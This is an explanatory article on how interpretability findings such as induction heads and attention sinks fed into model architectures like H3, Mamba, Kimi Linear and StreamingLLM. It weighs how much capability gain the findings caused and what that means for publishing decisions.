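# When interpretability findings speed up AI capabilities, and how labs decide what to publish

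## What interpretability finds and how a finding can make models more capable

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network's behaviour in terms of the computations its parts carry out.

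Much of this work has a safety motive. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic set out to reverse-engineer small language models, hoping the approach would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones. But understanding how a model works can also help people improve it. Sharkey and colleagues list faster and better-trained models among the field's possible benefits, alongside monitoring for dangerous behaviour. People disagree about how often such improvements have happened and whether researchers should withhold findings because of them. Most of the cases concern the transformer, the architecture behind modern large language models.

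### How a transformer predicts text

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to every vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

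Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The query is like a search term in a library catalogue, and the key is like the label on an item. The value is the content that the head passes on when the key matches the query.

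For the token at position *i*, the head multiplies its query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights *A* that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values *v*:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The head multiplies the result by one more weight matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position *i*. So queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves. The attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, so a head always has to attend to something.

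Keys and values also account for much of the computing resources needed to run a transformer. The model processes a prompt in one parallel pass, but it writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it processes only the newest token and compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). To avoid recomputing the earlier keys and values every time, the software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

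*OneComp* (2026), a paper on model compression, gives the size of the key-value cache as 2*BLTHd* numbers, where *B* is how many texts the model handles at once, *L* the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens in each text, *H* the number of key-value heads per layer and *d* the length of each key or value. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of length 128, *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) puts the cache for a single text of 2,048 tokens at about 1 GiB. The cache grows in proportion to the amount of text, so seven conversations of 4,096 tokens each need 14 GiB, more than the model's seven billion weights take up at the same precision. Finding out which stored keys and values a model can do without is therefore a way to save money, even if the research had a different aim.

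### Perplexity

Many experiments on language models report their results as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Take a passage the model has not seen in training, and at each position look up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss at that position is −ln *p*. Average the loss over *N* tokens, raise *e* to that power, and the result is the perplexity:

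$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perfect prediction would give 1, so lower is better.

AI developers disagree about how well a lower perplexity indicates a more capable model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks it does so well enough to serve as a shared yardstick between developers, and published the company's own figures with this proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is an excellent research tool but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity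 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores also change with the data and with the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models measured on the same unpublished code, support the first of these worries. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models. So a drop of a few hundredths can be large by one leading lab's standards, and models can improve a lot while their perplexity barely changes. Perplexity works best for comparing two versions of a model with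 the same tokenizer on the same text, which is how most of the experiments on interpretability findings use it.

### Features, circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who studied networks neuron by neuron found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, as long as each property is present only rarely. Researchers call these properties features. A feature might be "this text is in French" or "this line of code contains an error". It usually corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature yet.

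A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that pulls features out of superposition. It has two layers. The first maps an activation vector onto a much larger set of units, and the second tries to rebuild the original vector from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but also pushes the autoencoder to use few units at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for one feature. The rebuilding is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million units. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

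To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a statement is true, collects activations from examples with and without it, and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. This takes little compute and often works. But a probe detects a correlation, so the network may carry the information without using it.

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out some task, along with an account of what each part passes to the next. Researchers can check this account by ablating a part (switching it off) and seeing whether the behaviour breaks as predicted. Of all interpretability findings, a circuit comes closest to a description an engineer could build from. The best-known circuit in language models is the induction head.

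### The induction head, step by step

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in transformers with only two layers and no MLPs, where two heads, one in each layer, produce it together.

Take the sequence A B C A. The model has to predict a fifth token, and the pattern suggests B.

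The first head, in the first layer, is a previous-token head. At every position it attends mainly to the token just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. After this step each position holds its own token and a record of the one before it:

| Position | Token | Record added by the first head | Fits a search for "preceded by A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
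| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The second head, in the second layer, is the induction head. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records left by the first head, not from the tokens themselves. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, which gets most of the attention. The value at position 2 encodes the token there, B. The head copies B into the residual stream at position 4, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

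The keys are shifted by one place, so a search for A finds B, the token that came after it. A model with a single layer can't do this, because the second head needs the first head's output. The mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. If there is no earlier A, the head attends to the first token of the text and does essentially nothing.

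Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads matter a great deal in models that people use. They studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They focused on in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it gets further into a text, which they measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Most of this ability appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump in in-context learning shifted with them.

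Olsson and colleagues report strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without MLPs. For large models, they have only correlational evidence that the heads produce most of it, and something else that changes when the heads form could be responsible. Olsson and colleagues also suspect that in large models the same heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would let the heads help with tasks such as translation, but they could not prove this from the mechanism.

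Despite those doubts, the finding is useful to anyone trying to build a better model. It identifies a concrete operation that successful language models perform, and testing for it takes little compute: train a small model and see whether it completes repeated random sequences. The designers of H3, an alternative to attention, started from roughly this idea.

### What counts as a gain, and three ways to get one

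A capability gain is a model doing more or better, or doing the same for less computation, memory or data. Efficiency belongs in the definition because a lab can convert savings into strength: if a given result takes half the computation, the other half can go into a larger model. The research group Epoch AI uses the term "software efficiency" for one part of this, reaching the same capability with less training computation. A gain that follows from research done for another purpose, such as safety, is a capability externality. (Some interpretability findings can also help people weaken a model's safeguards, but that is a different harm, and the subject here is acceleration.)

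A finding can deserve much less credit than the size of a gain suggests, because the gain might have come without it. Suppose a finding about attention lets a lab cut its memory use by 20%, but its engineers would have found the same saving by trial and error six months later. The finding's counterfactual contribution, meaning the part of the gain that would have come later or not at all without it, is only six months of that saving.

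In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) distinguished three ways an interpretability finding can make models more capable. The most obvious is a direct insight, where the interpretability work itself produces the improvement, for example when a change meant to make a network easier to understand also makes it perform better. They knew of no such case in 2023. The closest was SoLU, an architecture that made a network somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance.

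A finding can also motivate someone else's design. Hobbhahn and Chan gave two examples, both capability papers that cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation. They add that the papers' authors confirmed this.

Finally, interpretability can make models more capable by giving developers better tools. If developers could reliably see whether a network had learned a certain concept, they could adjust its training and try again much faster. Sharkey and colleagues describe other possibilities, such as choosing better training data by tracing how particular examples influence a model. These gains are probably the hardest for outsiders to see, because a lab that debugs its training runs with a probe may never mention it, whereas a lab that borrows a design idea tends to cite the source.

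Hobbhahn and Chan judged that, apart from the two papers, interpretability had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened otherwise. They did not find this especially reassuring, because interpretability might have been too far behind the state of the art to be useful to anyone. In that case, better tools would help both safety and capabilities.

### Four questions for every case

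Claims that interpretability sped up AI vary a lot in quality, and it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. Did the finding come first? Engineers often discover by trial and error that something works, and interpretability researchers explain it later. The explanation may lead to refinements, but it can't have caused the original discovery.
2. Did the designers use it? A citation is weak evidence, because researchers also cite work that they came across after the fact. A design that follows closely from the finding is better evidence, and so is the designers' own account of where they got the idea.
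3. Does a controlled comparison show a gain? The comparison should pit two models against each other that differ only in the change at issue, with the same data and the same computation. Otherwise the improvement may come from more careful tuning or simply from a longer training run.
4. Would the gain have come anyway? Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is always indirect: whether other teams reached the same design by another path, how soon they did so, and whether the idea was already in the older literature.

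The two papers that Hobbhahn and Chan singled out do well on the first two questions, because the induction-head work came first and the papers' authors said they had drawn on it. But calling a gain counterfactual means answering the fourth question, and the authors' confirmation that the work inspired them doesn't show what they would have built without it.

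## Case history: induction heads and the design of alternatives to attention

People who say that interpretability has sped up capabilities most often cite H3, a layer meant to replace most of the attention in a language model. H3 belongs to a family called state space models. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues) presented it in December 2022, and Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads had come out earlier that year.

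### State space models

In a transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between queries and keys, and the KV cache grows as well. A state space model avoids both problems. It reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, the state, from each token to the next:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here *u* is the input at position *i*, *x* is the state and *y* is the output. The matrix *A* determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B* determines what the new token adds to it, and *C* determines what the layer reads from it. *D* passes the input directly to the output. Producing the next token takes as much time and memory after 100,000 tokens as after 100.

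Reading one token at a time would make training slow. Early state space models avoided this by using the same *A*, *B* and *C* at every position, so a token *n* steps back always contributes *CAⁿB* times its input. The output is then a convolution, a sliding weighted sum with fixed weights, which a fast Fourier transform can compute for all *N* positions at once in roughly *N* log *N* steps, while attention needs *N*². The drawback is that the weights depend only on how far back a token is, not on which token it is.

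Linear attention, which dates from 2020, replaces softmax with a simpler score. This lets the model add up all past keys and values in one matrix of fixed size and multiply the query by that matrix. Fu and colleagues name linear attention as an inspiration for H3.

### Two recall tests

By 2022, state space models did well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on text, often by several points of perplexity. Fu and colleagues used two small artificial tasks, motivated by Olsson and colleagues' work on in-context learning, to find out what the state space models were missing.

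In the induction task, the model sees 30 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed its first appearance. In associative recall, the sequence lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task and tested them on 500 more. On the induction task, attention scored 100%. Two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6% and 6.8%, and random guessing gets 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: storing a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens at different positions.

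### How H3 recalls a value

Like attention, H3 computes a query *Q*, a key *K* and a value *V* for every token. It then combines them with two state space models and two multiplications:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift memory holds the last few inputs and moves each down one slot at every step, so the layer can read the key from one token ago. The diagonal memory keeps whatever enters it for the rest of the text.

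To prove that this layer can solve associative recall, Fu and colleagues wrote down weights that do it, with a separate head for each key. In the sequence "a 2 c 4 a", for example, the head for "a" has its key and query active only where the token is "a".

| Position | Token | Shift memory: was the last token "a"? | Enters the diagonal memory | Diagonal memory holds | Query: is this token "a"? | Output |
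|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | no | nothing | nothing | yes | nothing |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | no | nothing |
| 3 | c | no | nothing | 2 | no | nothing |
| 4 | 4 | no | nothing | 2 | no | nothing |
| 5 | a | no | nothing | 2 | yes | 2 |

At position 2 the previous token was "a", so the inner multiplication stores the value 2 in the diagonal memory. It does not store the 4 at position 4, which the head for "c" stores instead. At position 5 the current token is "a" again, and the multiplication with the query outputs the stored 2.

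H3 closely resembles an induction head. The shift memory serves as the previous-token head, and the query does the matching. But an attention head searches the earlier text when the query arises, whereas H3 has to store the answer beforehand in a memory of fixed size. This construction needs four heads for four keys, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

### What the layer gained on real text

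Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the same settings for every design. They also trained hybrids, in which two of the twelve layers use ordinary attention.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | no result |
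| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

Without attention, H3 beats Gated State Spaces by 3 points and comes within 0.4 of the transformer. With two attention layers added to each, H3's lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and both hybrids beat the transformer.

A design that scored barely above chance on the induction task thus overtook the transformer once it had two attention layers. The simplest explanation is that those two layers handle recall, so it hardly matters whether the other ten can. This affects how much credit the induction-head finding deserves, because all the larger language models in Fu and colleagues' main results, up to 2.7 billion weights, were hybrids, and earlier work on Gated State Spaces had already combined that layer with attention. On these numbers, a lab that had never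 heard of induction heads could have scored 19.8 instead of 19.6.

The recall scores are also an imperfect guide to performance on text. Gated State Spaces does worse than S4D on both tasks but better on OpenWebText.

Some of the paper's other gains have little to do with interpretability. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of that size, because most of its layers carry a state instead of a KV cache. FlashConv, a more efficient way to compute long convolutions on graphics processors, made training faster.

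### Hyena and Mamba

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 into a layer that alternates long convolutions with multiplications any number of times. Three of the researchers had also worked on H3. The team said it had grounded its tests in work on mechanistic interpretability, and it made the tests harder because a vocabulary of ten symbols shows only whether a model can do recall at all.

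Associative recall tests clearly guided Hyena's design. Poli and colleagues compared several ways of building its convolutions and adopted the one that did best on these tests. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena found the right value 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for H3.

On the Pile, a large text collection, a Hyena model with 355 million weights reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size. Hyena used about 18% less computation, which the paper rounds up to 20%. In the smaller pair of models, it saved almost no computation. Hyena saves computation by not comparing queries with keys, so the saving depends on text length relative to the model's width.

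In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) kept the tests but disagreed with the H3 paper about what it takes to pass them. Dao had co-led the work on H3. The two earlier papers made the layer respond to content by multiplying signals together, which is known as gating. Gu and Dao argued that this kind of gating can't adjust to varying distances between tokens. They showed this with selective copying, a task in which a model has to copy certain tokens and skip a random amount of filler between them. H3 got 57.0% right. When Gu and Dao kept H3's overall structure but replaced its inner state space model with their own, the score rose to 99.7%.

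Mamba made *B*, *C* and a step size Δ depend on the current token. A large Δ makes the layer overwrite its state with the new token, and a small Δ makes it skip the token. After training on induction sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved sequences of over a million tokens. No other model tested got beyond twice the training length.

Mamba also did well on real text. With 2.8 billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 6.22 on the Pile. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, scored 6.73 at that size and 6.51 at 6.9 billion weights. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba matched a stronger baseline, the best transformer recipe they knew of, in models of up to about 1.3 billion weights.

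The induction test gave Gu and Dao a reason to return to the idea of letting Δ vary over time, but it had nothing to do with the algorithm that made Mamba practical. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from selective copying and induction heads, but they also connect Δ to the gates of older recurrent networks and mention a 2020 paper that already let Δ vary. The obstacle had been speed, because the convolution trick no longer works once the matrices change from token to token. Gu and Dao overcame this by writing an algorithm that computes the recurrence quickly in the fastest part of a graphics processor's memory.

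### How much recall matters in ordinary text

Artificial tests can't show how often a model needs recall in real use. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same month as Mamba, measured this. The researchers trained 17 models of different designs and sizes on the Pile and looked at which tokens the attention-free models predicted worse than transformers did.

"Zoology: Measuring and Improving Recall in Efficient Language Models" singled out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as the second mention of a surname after a first name. It left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between transformers and their rivals. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights had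 a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model twenty times its size.

This was puzzling, because H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests. Arora and colleagues found that the tests were too easy, because each sequence had only one question, always at the end, and the vocabulary was small. They designed a harder version, multi-query associative recall. The model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then has to give the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn (4, 6, 1, 2, 3), with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. H3, Hyena and the similar RWKV scored above 90% only when their internal vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. With vectors of 64 numbers, attention solved the task at every sequence length tested.

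The paper's best evidence comes from a controlled experiment on models of about 360 million weights. Arora and colleagues took a simple convolutional model and added attention in three layers, but only for some of the tokens:

| Model | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|
| No attention | 11.01 |
| Attention at randomly chosen tokens | 12.94 |
| Attention only at tokens that had occurred earlier in the text | 9.54 |
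| Attention at all tokens, in three layers | 8.59 |
| Transformer, attention in every layer | 9.44 |

Attention helped the model when applied where recall might be needed, but hurt it when applied at random. This fits the earlier result that two attention layers removed most of H3's advantage. The hybrid with unrestricted attention in three layers beat the transformer while using 18% less computation.

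### The 2025 re-examination

Arora and colleagues attributed the gap to the design of the models, whose convolutions mix tokens with the same weights whatever the tokens are. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that some of the failures came from poor training. The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. They repeated the multi-query test in more than 3,000 training runs, varying this rate much more finely than before.

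Transformers did well across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most of them but reached almost perfect accuracy in a narrow window that the coarser grid of the earlier experiments could miss. A well-tuned Mamba solved sequences much longer than its internal vectors. Hyena also improved but still fell clearly short at small sizes.

This weakens the claim that these models can't do recall, but a design that works only in a narrow range of settings is still hard to train at scale, where every attempt costs a lot of money.

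Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that Mamba can solve the task with a single layer, while a transformer needs two. During training, Mamba showed no clear sign of the sudden change that marks the formation of induction heads, so it seems to do recall by a different mechanism. This matters for the causal claim because it means that designers took a behavioural test from the induction-head work but didn't have to copy the circuit to pass it.

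### Linear-attention hybrids in production

The clearest evidence that recall tests reached production comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) describes a model with 48 billion weights that uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three of every four attention layers are linear, and the fourth is full attention. The linear layers need no growing cache, so this design cuts the KV cache by up to 75%. With a million tokens of context, the model generates text up to six times as fast.

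The linear layers, called Kimi Delta Attention, refine an older design called DeltaNet. Plain linear attention adds every new key-value pair to its memory matrix *S*, so old and new values for the same key pile up. DeltaNet first looks up what the matrix already returns for the key *k*, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value *v*:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

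The factor *β* sets how strongly the layer corrects itself. Gated DeltaNet also decays the whole matrix at a rate that depends on the input. Kimi Delta Attention gives each channel of the memory its own decay rate.

The experiments in *Kimi Linear* begin with small models on three artificial tasks, including multi-query recall. Moonshot's layer reached the highest accuracy as sequences grew to 2,048 tokens, and it learned faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, failed all three tasks in this setup. The paper justifies the recall test by citing Arora and colleagues on its close correlation with performance on real text. The design keeps some full attention because, according to the paper, retrieval from long contexts is still the main weakness of purely linear models.

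Research on recall explains why mixing linear and full attention layers makes sense, but Moonshot chose the ratio by trial and error, which any lab could have done without that research. It trained models with different mixes and compared their perplexity on held-out text. Three linear layers for each full one gave the lowest perplexity, 5.65. Equal numbers gave 5.66, seven to one gave 5.70, and full attention throughout gave 5.77.

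The research notes *Kimi K3* report that Moonshot's 2026 model K3 uses a reworked Kimi Delta Attention that runs about ten times more efficiently on the hardware.

Alibaba adopted a similar design in Qwen3-Next in 2025, with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, and has kept it in later Qwen models. The case that recall tests guided the choice is weaker for Qwen. Gated DeltaNet was designed for recall, since it treats its state as a store of keys and values, but Alibaba could have picked it for its perplexity or speed alone.

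Researchers still use multi-query recall to test new designs. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) used it to compare two gates for a linear-attention layer. With 1,024 pairs to remember, the layer recalled 57% of the values with one gate and 34% with the other, although the better gate needed only a quarter as much memory.

### How much credit the induction-head work deserves

In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Wache (2023) brought the case to the attention of people worried about AI risk, calling H3 a real-world example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Wache didn't expect H3 or Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Still, the example made Wache take the downsides of publishing more seriously.

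Chan, who had written *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* with Hobbhahn partly because of the concern over H3, replied in a comment on the case study. Chan wrote that other capability papers had credited interpretability before, but none of their advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models as far as Chan knew, and none had held up at larger scale. The same is true of most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. Chan added that a single advance that did hold up could have a very large effect, so one failed example is weak evidence either way.

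Three years on, the doubts about scale look wrong. Kimi K3 and the recent Qwen models are large commercial systems, and most of their attention layers use designs related to those Wache and Chan discussed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether those models do the same.

Chan's doubt about interpretability's contribution holds up better. Neither Kimi nor Qwen uses the H3 or Hyena layer. Kimi's linear layers do contain a short convolution, and removing it raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70. This convolution may have come from H3, whose shift memory, Gu and Dao point out, amounts to a standard local convolution. But local convolutions were common long before H3, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link.

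The ideas that did reach production also have older origins. Arora and colleagues trace research on associative recall back to 1969. In the 2010s, researchers were testing recurrent networks on a version of the task very similar to the one in the H3 paper, which cites a 2016 paper for the task. Linear attention dates from 2020, and researchers combined it with DeltaNet's correction rule in early 2021, months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads.

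The induction-head work gave researchers a reason to care about this test in particular: evidence that recall drives in-context learning in real language models. That probably sped things up, since Fu and colleagues went straight to recall instead of searching for the weakness. But the weakness would probably have been found before long anyway. Arora and colleagues located it by sorting tokens according to how badly each model predicted them, which requires no knowledge of a model's internals. The induction-head work probably led some researchers to focus on recall months earlier than they otherwise would have, perhaps a year or more. Nothing in the record suggests that linear-attention hybrids exist today only because of it.

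### What citations can and cannot show

Citations show that the induction-head papers came before H3 and that H3's designers had read them. They can also show what the designers used those papers for, but only if one checks the passage where each citation appears. Wache supports the link with a sentence from the H3 paper that says "inspired by the construction of" Olsson and colleagues' work, but that sentence is about a proof that a two-layer attention model can solve associative recall, not about H3. Fu and colleagues provide better support elsewhere in the same paper, where they write that research into the mechanisms of language models informed both the design of H3 and their choice of artificial tasks.

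Wache quotes Hyena's designers as saying that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, including that of Olsson and colleagues. The quote may overstate how much Hyena depended on this research, since people often write this way when they thank colleagues, and the designers had already built H3 by then.

Counting citations can make an influence look broader than it is. Christopher Ré co-wrote three of the four papers H3, Hyena, Mamba and Zoology, and Tri Dao also co-wrote three, so the four are not independent evidence. Much of the early evidence comes from one group of collaborators who reused the same tests across papers.

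Later papers can also misattribute credit. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) write that Olsson and colleagues introduced the artificial associative recall task, although researchers had already been using it for years. A reader who traced the task's history back from their paper would credit interpretability research with inventing it.

Designs developed independently are better evidence of what would have happened without the induction-head work. DeltaNet came out of research on networks that rewrite their own temporary weights, and it had a recall-oriented memory before anyone had described an induction head. The Gated State Spaces hybrid came before H3 and turned out to be almost as good. Both cases suggest that the induction-head work made less difference than the citations imply. But citations could also understate its influence, because a company that used an idea from interpretability and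 never published the resulting design would leave no citation.

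## Experiments on attention sinks, from discovery to production models

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the attention although it carries little meaning. Research on sinks allows a stricter test than research on induction heads, where the case rests largely on citations and designers' accounts of what inspired them. Several teams have trained pairs of models that differ in little except how they handle sinks, and some of the resulting designs are now in large commercial models.

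### Why a head has to attend to something

To turn scores *x* into weights *A*, softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the sum:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head has no way to ignore all the tokens it scores. Suppose a head gives four irrelevant tokens a score of −5 each. Softmax assigns each a weight of 25%, just as it would if all four scores were +5, and the head adds the average of four irrelevant values to the residual stream.

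Trained models get around this by giving the first token a high score by default:

| Situation | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, no sink | −5, −5, −5, −5 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Nothing relevant, first token as sink | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 98.0%, 0.7%, 0.7%, 0.7% |
| Second token relevant, first token as sink | 5, 7, 0, 0 | 11.9%, 87.9%, 0.1%, 0.1% |

This works only if the first token's value is close to zero, so that the 98% of attention it receives adds almost nothing to the head's output. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked several models in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and found that the first token's value vector is far shorter than the others. Setting it to exactly zero reduced performance very little.

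Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the first token gets its special key in models such as Llama 2 7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers always apply the same fixed transformation to it.
2. This pushes its vector in a direction that one early MLP amplifies enormously. A few entries grow to hundreds or thousands of times their usual size. Researchers call these massive activations.
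3. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. Since the few huge entries dominate, the first token's vector comes out nearly the same in every text.
4. Its key is therefore nearly constant too, and many heads learn queries that match it.
5. An MLP near the end of the network cancels the huge entries.

The word itself hardly matters. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

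Other models form sinks through different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and structure in the key weights. Disrupting any of these weakens, moves or removes the sink in GPT-2. But models that lack one of them still have sinks, so the pressure to form a sink seems to be general even though the circuit varies.

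### StreamingLLM: keeping four tokens

A chatbot that runs all day can't keep every key and value in memory. Window attention limits memory use by keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that perplexity jumps with this method as soon as the text outgrows the cache and the first token drops out.

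To find out why, they plotted the attention of Llama 2 7B and found that heads above the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. In the example above, deleting the first token raises each of the other three weights from 0.7% to 33%. A head that was contributing almost nothing now adds a lot of irrelevant information, and this happens throughout the network.

The first tokens might still have mattered for their content, since a book's opening words could be informative. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing them with line breaks. They measured perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens:

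| What the cache holds | Perplexity of Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

So the first tokens matter because of their position and hardly at all because of their content. The fix, StreamingLLM, requires no retraining. It permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones, and numbers positions by their place in the cache rather than in the text. Keeping one initial token lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, while keeping four lowered it to 9.59 and eight to 9.54. Losing the first tokens affected Falcon-7B much less, raising its perplexity from 12.12 to 17.90.

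With this change, models from four families stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues also fed chat models a continuous stream of exam questions. Llama 2 70B answered 0.12% of the easier set correctly with window attention and 91.37% with StreamingLLM, which was about what it scored when it saw each question separately.

StreamingLLM's headline speedup of up to 22.2 times is relative to recomputing the whole window for every new token, the only other method that gave acceptable text. StreamingLLM keeps a model from breaking down once the text outgrows the window, which was useful enough for NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face to add it to their software for running models. It doesn't extend the model's memory, because whatever leaves the window is gone.

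### The sink term in gpt-oss

If a head needs somewhere to put spare attention, a designer can provide a place other than a token. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of softmax so that the attention weights can add up to less than one. Xiao and colleagues tried this in small models with 160 million parameters, but it helped only partly because the models still relied on other early tokens. A learned placeholder token at the start of every training text worked better. With that token and a window of recent tokens in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, and keeping more initial tokens did not improve it.

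OpenAI put a related idea into gpt-oss, the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it pay no attention to any token. The card describes this in words. Written out, with *s* for the learned number, it is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

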